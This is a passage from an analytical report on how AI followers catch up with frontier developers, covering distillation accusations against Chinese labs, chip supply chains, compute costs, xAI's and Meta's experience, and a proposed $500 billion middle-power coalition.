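Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

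Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, but it relied on account and network data that outsiders can't check. It also competes with these companies and used the disclosure to argue for controls on chip exports. *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that CNN had asked all three companies for comment, but included no reply. DeepSeek had not publicly answered similar accusations from OpenAI either.

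The dispute grew in July, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public only two weeks before K3 came out, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Other critics pointed to the lack of published evidence and argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers. Two weeks is too short to pretrain a frontier model but might be long enough for some final fine-tuning. Xian's reply also doesn't address the exchanges with earlier Claude models that Anthropic had reported in February.

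In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: the three Anthropic had already named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" (NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). They also objected to DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims,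 vows countermeasures*).

OpenAI also accused Moonshot, saying on 30 September that it had stopped a large attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and believed that a core group of those involved had links to the company. But this is weak evidence about Kimi K3. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that the campaign began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's release, so anything Moonshot gained at the peak could only have helped later models.

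### How much distilled data helps

Distillation needs little data compared with pretraining. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, to turn other companies' open models into reasoning models. MiniMax may have collected 30 to 80 times as much from Claude, and Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

The data DeepSeek collected from Claude looks much less important. DeepSeek made only about 1 per cent of the exchanges, which on Lambert's estimate comes to less than the 6.4 billion tokens of examples used to fine-tune R1. On the same estimate, a third of the total would be 8 to 21 times the size of that set, though CNAS writes that even a third would exceed it "by orders of magnitude". DeepSeek may have obtained more from other companies' models, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

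The best public evidence of what students gain comes from DeepSeek's work with R1, in which the students were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives their scores on competition mathematics (AIME), other mathematics problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 80% | 97% | 72% |
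| Largest student | 32 billion | 73% | 94% | 62% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 56% | 93% | 49% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 29% | 84% | 34% |

The students kept most of the teacher's skill on MATH, but the smallest one scored little better on GPQA than the 25 per cent it would get by guessing. By Epoch AI's comparison, distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. Savings on a single test are therefore weak evidence of general ability.

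The evidence on distillation is thinner for broad ability. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet users preferred GPT-5's answers only 56 per cent of the time. However, mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI concludes, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Student models also need their own reinforcement learning to reason well on many kinds of task.

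*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, accepts that a frontier model's outputs give a student model a very good start, but argues that they are far from the main reason for Chinese progress. CNAS considers distillation more important, arguing that companies in such a competitive market would hardly do it if it weren't worth the effort. That shows only that the data are worth more than they cost, and they may cost very little. To measure the effect directly, someone would have to train the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody outside the companies has the distilled data. Until someone runs that test, the best available estimate of the effect is several-fold, and the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development remains unproven.

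### Stolen weights and stolen methods

Stealing a model's weights saves the whole cost of training it. In his case studies, Cottier saw no sign that leaks or espionage had mattered for models like GPT-3, though he noted that thieves prefer to stay hidden. The clearest public case is from 2023, when someone leaked Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers.

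Weights are easier to guard than ideas because the files are large. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, which would take 47 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. If the developer limited uploads from the servers holding them to one megabyte a second, the transfer would take four days, giving security staff time to notice. American developers have invested heavily in protecting their weights against hackers and disloyal employees, according to CNAS. But these defences don't stop distillation, which uses answers that the developer sends out on purpose.

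A method may fit in a few lines of code or in an employee's memory. It can also be more useful than a stolen model in the long run. At the frontier's recent pace, a stolen model falls 14 points behind in a year unless the thief can improve it or steal the next one, while someone who has the methods can keep building models.

### Catching up and overtaking

A follower can catch up with the leaders by copying them, but to overtake them it needs better methods or data than they have. Epoch AI asks whether either could make up for having a tenth as much compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. An improvement narrows this kind of gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. If both become three times as efficient, the leaders still have ten times as much effective compute.

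A shortage of compute may push followers to find better methods. They have to use compute efficiently, and they can take risks that a leader would avoid in a run costing many times more. But testing ideas takes compute, some methods work best at large scale, and the leaders can pay for the best researchers. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore expects the leaders to innovate faster, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough elsewhere.

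Copying the leaders' methods helps followers less than one might expect, because leaders also learn from followers and new knowledge takes time to use. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need a three-month training run to apply what it had learned. Of the three approaches Epoch AI considers, distillation favours followers most clearly, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

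Kimi K2.5 provides a rough check on this. Two common estimates suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 3- to 6-fold a year, or 1.7- to 2.4-fold in six months. That would leave a factor of between 4 and 7 of Moonshot's elevenfold saving over GPT-5 unexplained. Copying could account for the gap, but so could Moonshot's own ideas or an error in the speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute.

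### What happens if the leaders close up

Leaders can narrow all these routes except open weights, which depend on whoever publishes them. The simplest step is to publish later or not at all. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper by nine. Delays of that length would matter more today, when followers are usually four to eight months behind. But a product on sale shows what is possible even if nobody explains how it works. Although OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, DeepSeek released R1 four months after the first version of o1. The American agencies say distillation helped.

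A company can also divide its research so that few employees know the whole recipe and anyone who leaves has less to take to a rival. This slows research, because people in separate teams can't build on each other's results or spot each other's mistakes. Employees can still move freely, because most of the leading American companies are in California, which does not enforce non-compete clauses.

Restricting the best models would do the most against distillation. A follower can't train on answers it never sees, so if the leader holds a model back for six months, the follower has to learn from an older one. But the leader would lose revenue, and revenue from customers pays for most of Anthropic's compute. According to Help Net Security, the American agencies suggest a cheaper measure, giving suspected distillers weaker models or less detailed reasoning. Honest customers would also get worse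 service if a company wrongly suspected them.

If all these measures worked, followers would have to pay for many more experiments themselves. OpenAI spent 41 times as much as MiniMax on compute outside final training runs, so MiniMax could repeat only a small part of that research. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower gets four-fifths of its speed from learning from the leader. If that learning stopped, its gap with the leader would grow from 7 points to about 18 in a year.

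The opposing argument is that followers can keep up even if only a few routes stay open. Researchers keep moving between labs, many of the ideas behind recent advances were public before anyone made them work at scale, and every developer can train on the outputs of one good open-weight model. Cottier's guess that independent discovery of GPT-3 would have taken six months suggests that secrecy delays followers by months rather than years, although GPT-3 was much cheaper to build than today's frontier models.

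Recent experience with Anthropic's Mythos models partly supports this reply. Anthropic let only approved organisations use them, yet by the end of September 2026 it was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. But the restriction was only partial, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still on sale, and the American agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from both by the middle of the year. Nobody has yet tested what happens when leaders withhold every model near the frontier.

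Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that closing these routes would set followers back only temporarily, and would hurt independent laboratories more than big technology companies. Xiaomi has data from its devices and ByteDance has its videos, but companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable source. Closing the routes could therefore reduce the number of followers without slowing the richest ones very much.

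## What is needed besides money?

A company that knew everything the leading developers know would still need chips, a site with enough electricity, people who can keep a large training run going, and data for post-training. All of these cost money, but some take years to get at any price, and a company or government can block access to a few of them.

### The chip supply chain

Only a few companies can make a frontier AI chip. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make processors that other companies design. South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. The table's shares for fabrication,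 memory and packaging are rough because they come from an unsigned analysis, Closelooknet (2026). The design share is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Step | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | All |
| Fabrication | TSMC | About 92% of the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | About 88% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and ASE | About 75% |
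| Design | Nvidia | Over 60% of AI computing capacity; Google and Amazon have much of the rest |

A newcomer could not build its own chip supply chain soon enough to be useful. TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing its first Arizona factory to mass production there, even though it already had the know-how and the customers. China has the strongest reason to try, but Closelooknet expects it to stay shut out of the most advanced AI chips through 2030.

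That leaves buying or renting chips. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on how a group of middle powers could build frontier AI, Leicht guesses that the project would need at least 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips over four years, though he says he is no expert on chips and could be far off. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 3 million would equal about 7.5 million H100s. By Epoch AI's estimate, the world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were probably using fewer than 4 million. But world capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If that continues, the same order will be only 11 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2026.

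Securing a supply of hardware is the harder part. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it could make in 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future, calculates that if half of all EUV lithography capacity went to AI chips, it could produce enough chips to draw 390 to 430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. That is 5 to 15 per cent more than the 373 gigawatts the project forecasts, and memory or packaging may run short before lithography does.

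A newcomer that can't wait has to rent chips, at prices well above the $2 an hour that an H100 used to cost. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. That is about $5.27 per chip-hour for a mix of older and newer chips. Google reportedly pays SpaceX about twice as much per chip for new chips.

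### Which countries have the compute

Estimates of national shares differ partly because some count chips by location and others by ownership. A chip that Microsoft runs in Finland counts as Finnish under the first method and American under the second.

| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
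| Computing power of chips sold, by owner | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% |
| Power draw of chips, by owner | 2026 | No figure | About 11% |
| Assumption by the AI Futures Project | 2026 | 87% | 11% |

Epoch AI made the first two estimates for China. The 71 per cent covers only the five largest American cloud companies, so the full American share must be higher. Those five held 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips from Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. It assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to China.

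The gigawatt figure is Europe 2031's interpretation of Epoch AI's data. China's share is about twice as high when measured in watts as in computing power, which implies that Chinese-owned chips do about half as much computing per watt as the world average. One reason is that American export rules keep the best chips from Chinese buyers.

The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. China's five per cent of the world's stock is about a million H100 equivalents, so one year's smuggling would raise its total by around a tenth, or less if many of the chips were older A100s. Reports suggest that smuggling continued in 2025, but even a generous allowance for it would leave China far behind the United States.

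Everyone else has very little computing power. The European Union hosted less than 5 per cent of high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

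### Why waiting for power costs more than the power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. The model covers construction, equipment, taxes, electricity and revenue over twelve years. In the United States, such a data centre would be worth about $10 billion over its life, and the table shows how much each setback would reduce that value.

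| Setback | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

The price of electricity matters relatively little because the chips cost so much more. In the main scenario, electricity takes less than 5 per cent of revenue. The data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a year's delay postpones more than $2 billion, while the money already spent on construction earns nothing. An owner should therefore be willing to pay twice the American price for electricity to open a year earlier.

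Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude the search for land and the early permits. The Emirati figure also excludes the effects of the war between the United States and Iran. If a long conflict delayed projects by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the Emirates would drop from first to sixth place among the ten countries compared.

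Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that their precise dollar amounts depend on many assumptions about prices and revenue that nobody can check. The data centre they consider is too small for frontier training and earns money by selling computing time. A developer trying to keep up with the frontier loses more by waiting. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a cluster just large enough for the largest training run when it is approved would supply only 1/25 of the compute needed for the largest run 24 months later. After Germany's 42 months, it would supply about 1/280.

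Much of this delay comes from permits, grid queues and scarce electrical equipment, and a determined builder can avoid some of it. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months. Leicht points out that Germany, usually slow to build, put up liquefied gas terminals within ten months when it lost Russian supplies in 2022. But these were exceptions that a government or a very large company pushed through.

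### People and know-how

A frontier developer doesn't need a huge staff. Anthropic had 300 employees in 2023, according to The Information, and about 940 at the end of 2024, when it was already competing with OpenAI and Google to build the best model. It had 5,300 in September 2026. These totals include sales, legal and support staff, so the research teams are smaller.

Hiring people who have already done the work is expensive, partly because they have much to lose by leaving. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, outstanding options on Anthropic's shares were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June 2026. Holders could not yet exercise $48.1 billion of them. That averages about $9 million for each of 5,300 employees, and early researchers probably hold far more. A rival would have to compensate recruits for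 what they gave up, on top of paying a salary. According to press reports in 2025, Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher $250 million over four years.

Anthropic's IPO could weaken this hold on staff, who will be able to sell their vested shares in stages and may then feel free to leave. But the company keeps granting new stock awards. Its stock-based pay rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

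Where researchers work also matters. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) cites 2022 data showing that 57 per cent of the world's top AI researchers worked in the United States and 16 per cent in the United Kingdom, France and Germany combined. It gives 28 per cent for China, but this must refer to a broader group, because the three shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The figures are four years old, and they count people who wrote good papers, who may not be the best at training large models.

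Some of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and find it hard to write down. It includes noticing early that a long training run is going wrong, or judging which results from small experiments will hold at a thousand times the scale. Nobody has measured how much of the know-how is tacit. Teams copying GPT-3 could replace part of it with money, but a failed run at today's scale could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and set a team back several months.

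### Data for post-training

Many reinforcement learning tasks are set in environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a copy of a company's software with files, tools and an automatic check of the result. Prices are mostly private, but in 2025 Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a single year.

If an expert earning $100 an hour needs ten hours to write and check one hard task, 10,000 tasks cost $10 million. A developer may want that many in each of dozens of professions, and it has to replace them once its models can solve them. A rich newcomer could afford this, but it would have more difficulty finding out which tasks also make a model better at other work, which takes experiments.

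Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is a cheaper source of data, though it may cost more than it appears to. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Applied to its revenue of $33 billion over nine months, that share is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These customers probably include AI developers who trained on Claude's answers, but also others who broke different rules, so the amount is an upper limit on what rivals paid Anthropic for data.

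### xAI: to the frontier in two years, then into renting

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, long after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had started. xAI built its first large cluster, Colossus 1 in Memphis, in 122 days, according to *SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026). Its Grok 3 model took the lead on the Intelligence Index in February 2025, and Grok 4 followed in July. A newcomer with enough money reached the frontier in about two years.

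xAI invested $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that went through SpaceX's share documents. Tesla Mag gives $16.4 billion for the third quarter. Together these come to at least $36.8 billion since the start of 2025, without counting the second quarter of 2026. The Decoder reports that xAI's operating losses grew from $1.56 billion in 2024 to $6.36 billion in 2025. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026.

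In May 2026, SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The deal covered over 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts, available within the month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Musk said that xAI had already moved its training to a newer cluster, Colossus 2. But *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that engineers had struggled with mismatched chips and slow connections to the company's other data centres.

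Mixing older and newer chips is a much bigger problem in pretraining than in inference. In pretraining, thousands of chips work on the same step and have to exchange results before starting the next, so the slowest ones hold up the rest. In inference, customers' requests don't depend on each other, so an older chip can answer one while a newer chip answers another. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives this as the reason Colossus 1 suited Anthropic's needs better than xAI's. By building so fast, xAI ended up with a cluster it could not use well for its main purpose.

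Renting out compute has since become a large business. SpaceX's AI division took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating profit of $431 million. It had taken in $818 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) puts renting at more than half of SpaceX's revenue. That is slightly too high, because the accounting line that includes rent makes up 48 per cent of revenue and also covers Grok for businesses and the programming tool Cursor.

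SpaceXAI ranked fourth among laboratories in September. Musk has given its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, lower priority and warned that renting out chips might pay better than developing AI. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* cites a post in which Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School called the Anthropic deal "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model". It may be too early to dismiss Grok, because SpaceX kept Colossus 2 partly to train Grok 5, and at these rents even a strong developer might rent out chips that its own customers don't use. But xAI had too few customers to use the hardware it built, and adding more could not solve that problem.

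### Meta: chips, staff and still a gap

Meta started with more than xAI did. It had run a respected AI laboratory for a decade, and at the end of 2025 it was one of the four largest owners of AI compute. It invested about $72 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and servers, although many of these serve its advertising and social networks. Meta took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Llama 3 405B, and its Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed users.

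Meta then tried to buy what it lacked. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It also offered researchers from OpenAI and other rivals some of the highest pay packages in the industry. By the end of the year it was renting chips from other companies as well. Heffernan lists Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana at 1,632 megawatts, about equal to SpaceX's total computing capacity at the end of September.

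In October 2026, after sixteen months of hiring, Meta was just behind the three leaders. Its best model scored at most 50 on the Intelligence Index, at least 8 points behind the leading model but ahead of every Chinese model. Leicht blames the gap on infighting in Meta's new laboratory, though this is hard to judge from outside.

Anthropic is ahead of both companies, even though it rents nearly all its chips and had fewer than 1,000 employees when Meta had tens of thousands. Its founders had worked on GPT-3, and it has concentrated on language models ever since. This suggests that an experienced team that stays together matters more than owning data centres. But three companies are too few to settle the matter, and Anthropic also had billions of dollars to spend.

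### How long each obstacle lasts, and who can refuse

The times in the table are rough estimates for a newcomer with tens of billions of dollars and no experience. These times overlap, since a company can hire while it builds.

| Obstacle | Time to remove it | Basis | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate supply of advanced chips | Beyond 2030 | China's progress; TSMC in Arizona | ASML and other equipment makers, and their governments |
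| New data centres with power | 2 to 3.5 years; about 1 year at the fastest | Carnegie's national figures; Abilene | The host government and the grid operator |
| A team able to work near the frontier | About 2 years | xAI | No single party |
| A large order of new chips | 1 to 2 years | Memory sold out a year ahead | Nvidia, TSMC, the memory makers and their governments |
| Post-training data | Up to a year | Judgement, since prices are mostly private | No single party, unless the data come from a rival's model |
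| Rented chips | A few months | Anthropic's deal with SpaceX | The owner and its government |

The team row covers only getting close to the frontier. Meta has been trying to reach it for longer, and no late entrant has yet shown how long it takes to become able to stay there.

Outsiders can block a newcomer most effectively by withholding chips. The newcomer needs every part of the chip supply chain, so a refusal by the Netherlands, Taiwan or the United States could be enough to stop it. A company on good terms with all three only has to wait its turn for chips, but one that they shut out faces the longest wait in the table, whatever its budget.

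No one can veto a developer's access to power, because a developer that one country turns away can build in another. No one can veto the hiring of researchers in general either, although governments control visas and employers can make leaving very expensive.

Renting is the quickest way to get chips, and the easiest for someone else to end. Musk has reserved the right to take back the chips SpaceX rents to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The programmer Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, SpaceX won't need a reason once the fixed terms of its agreements end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could then have 90 days to move the work of several hundred thousand chips elsewhere.

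## Which states could build a frontier model, and at what price?

A government can borrow against future taxes, change its own planning laws and run a project for years without customers, which xAI and Meta could not do. Chinese companies already trail the American leaders by only months, so the open question is whether middle powers, the other states with substantial wealth, industry or technical talent, could also build a frontier model. Several have national AI programmes, but the budgets are all small compared with those of the leading developers.

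### What national programmes have bought

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives most of the figures for South Korea, Japan and the European Union.

| State | Money and chips | Models |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | State support for competing groups of companies; over 260,000 Nvidia chips for government and industry, announced in October 2025 | Eight on Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025, four more in the first half of 2026 |
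| Japan | 44 investors in Noetra, a venture chosen by a state agency; about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips planned | Models for robots and factories, in development |
| European Union | Up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven "gigafactories" (large AI data centres), with at least €20 billion sought from investors | None yet from this programme |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years, approved in 2024; some 38,000 chips that start-ups can rent cheaply | Models for Indian languages, from Sarvam and others |
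| United Arab Emirates | A campus of up to 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, announced with the United States in May 2025 | The Falcon family |
| Switzerland | Time on Alps, a public supercomputer with over 10,000 Nvidia chips | Apertus, 70 billion parameters, September 2025 |

South Korea has achieved the most for the money it has spent. It has eight models on a list of notable models for 2025, which is a good result for a country of its size. Its science ministry counts 59 American and 35 Chinese models on the same list. But notable models are not necessarily near the frontier, and Brookings judges that the Korean ones are not on par with the best American and Chinese systems.

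In February 2025 the EU hoped to put €20 billion into gigafactories, but the tender that the European Commission opened on 30 July 2026 offers only €10 billion in public money, about half of which has to come from national governments. Even if investors add €20 billion, the total would be about $35 billion, less than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 alone.

Switzerland's experience shows that a state that buys only the chips for a final training run gets a much weaker model than a commercial follower does. Its two federal institutes of technology trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5 a few months later. But the Swiss team used only data whose owners had not objected, and it released Apertus without the reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning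 model. Moonshot also had a more efficient design, and perhaps other companies' models to learn from.

The Emirates chose to work with the leading AI superpower. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, such alignment gives a country advanced technology quickly, without the full cost of developing it. But the junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from India and the Emirates that complete independence is unrealistic for most nations, though it argues that they need not therefore depend on the United States or China.

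### What $500 billion would pay for

In June 2026, Leicht proposed that a coalition of democracies make a serious attempt at a frontier model by paying for a company run like an American laboratory. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the company, so that politicians would not run the research. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely first members. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be valuable members, but he thinks they have too much to lose if joining damages their relations with the US government.

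| Item | Cost over four years | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275 billion to $300 billion | 3 million Blackwell-class chips, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts |
| Political compensation | $80 billion | Cheaper electricity for industry, payments to host regions and to people who lose out |
| Staff | $65 billion | Seven founders, 150 senior researchers, 3,000 technical staff |
| Rented compute | $25 billion | Chips to use until the new data centres open |
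| Buying existing firms | $25 billion | About half of the coalition's AI sector, including teams such as Mistral's |
| Energy | $13 billion | $3 billion for electricity, $10 billion for grids and power plants |
| Foreign coding agents | $3 billion | American AI programmers for the first 18 months |
| Total | $486 billion to $511 billion | |

The items add up to roughly his headline figure, but he calls the total an informed guess and is confident of his chip numbers only to within a factor of ten. Chips and data centres make up more than half of the cost, so an error there would change the total most.

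| Assumption about chips and data centres | Cost of that item | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht's figures | $275 billion to $300 billion | $486 billion to $511 billion |
| 5 to 6 gigawatts at Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt | $190 billion to $228 billion | $401 billion to $439 billion |
| Half as many chips | $138 billion to $150 billion | $349 billion to $361 billion |
| Twice as many chips | $550 billion to $600 billion | $761 billion to $811 billion |

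Leicht sets his price above what large American companies pay because the coalition would be an inexperienced builder in a crowded market. Renting 3 million chips of similar speed at the price Google reportedly pays SpaceX would cost about $295 billion a year, as much as buying them and their buildings. The $25 billion he allots to temporary compute would cover 20 months' rent on a cluster like the one Anthropic leases from SpaceX.

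Leicht's staff budget overestimates one cost and probably underestimates another. Its parts add up to $62.5 billion, close enough to $65 billion. But he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, who would cost $3 billion to $4.8 billion over four years at $5 million to $8 million a year each. He also sets aside at least $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits forfeit when they leave an American laboratory. Anthropic's employees held an average of about $9 million each in options they could not yet exercise, and compensating 3,000 recruits like them would cost $27 billion. Neither error changes the overall total by more than a few per cent.

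Three million chips may not be enough. Running for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, they would do about 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP, or 45 times as much as the run that produced Grok 4. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they will reach that size around the end of 2027, before most of the coalition's data centres could open. If growth slows to 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which the world's stock of chips has recently grown, they will reach it in autumn 2028. Leicht hopes for a frontier model about two years after the launch, which would have been mid-2028 if the project had begun when he wrote. His budget would therefore be enough to meet that timetable only if the largest runs start growing more slowly.

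Leicht told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price, because there would be fewer chips left to buy and the laboratories would be further ahead. Spending would also have to continue after the first four years, since a chip keeps only about 27 per cent of its value over that time at the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use. Anthropic pays for new hardware mostly with revenue from customers, but the coalition would have a new model and no established business to sell it through. Leicht suggests selling first to governments and firms that need high security, and accepts that subsidies would probably have to continue for some time.

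### How large a sacrifice is that?

Spread evenly, $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives two historical comparisons from the United States. The table compares them with the coalition's burden, using rounded figures for national output.

| Who pays | Yearly output | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Germany alone | About $5 trillion | 2.5% |
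| EU, Canada and Australia | About $25 trillion | 0.5% |
| The same with Britain, Japan and South Korea | About $35 trillion | 0.36% |
| United States, Manhattan Project, peak year | | 0.4% |
| United States, NASA during the Apollo programme, peak year | | 0.8% |

The coalition could therefore afford the project by spending a share of its output that a rich democracy has sustained before. A single European country would have to spend roughly what a country spends on its military. The comparison with American programmes slightly understates the burden, because the American figures are for peak years and the coalition's are averages. If half the money were spent in the year the chips arrived, the smaller coalition would spend 1 per cent of its output that year, a larger share than the United States spent on NASA at the height of Apollo.

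A coalition of middle powers would also get less for its money than the United States would. Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considered an American project that took over private companies' existing chips. Pooling alone would give it four to five times the compute of the largest existing project. They estimated that if it also spent at the level of the Apollo program, it could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. The middle powers have few chips to pool, so they would have to buy new ones, nearly all from an American company, while the American government might be trying to stop them.

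Raising the money would be hard too. Brookings estimates that a more modest effort, aimed at AI for industry and robots, would cost several hundred billion dollars, and says that existing European and national funds could plausibly supply tens of billions. New joint borrowing would probably face a court challenge, and changing the EU's budget requires every member state to agree. The EU also starts repaying its pandemic recovery fund debt in 2028, in the middle of the project. Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen, and wrote the plan partly to show people who talk about independence what it would cost.

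### The hopeful case

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic, arguing that middle powers can produce frontier models together if they pool chips, researchers and data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-wrote it. A companion essay on the OECD's AI website, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, explains that training is a large one-time cost, like writing a book, while inference is like printing copies. Ten countries can share the cost of training and still each run the model on their own machines under their own laws. CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus show that governments can share large technical projects.

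The economics of this argument are sound, but its numbers cover too little. The memo projects these costs for the leading developer:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Largest cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

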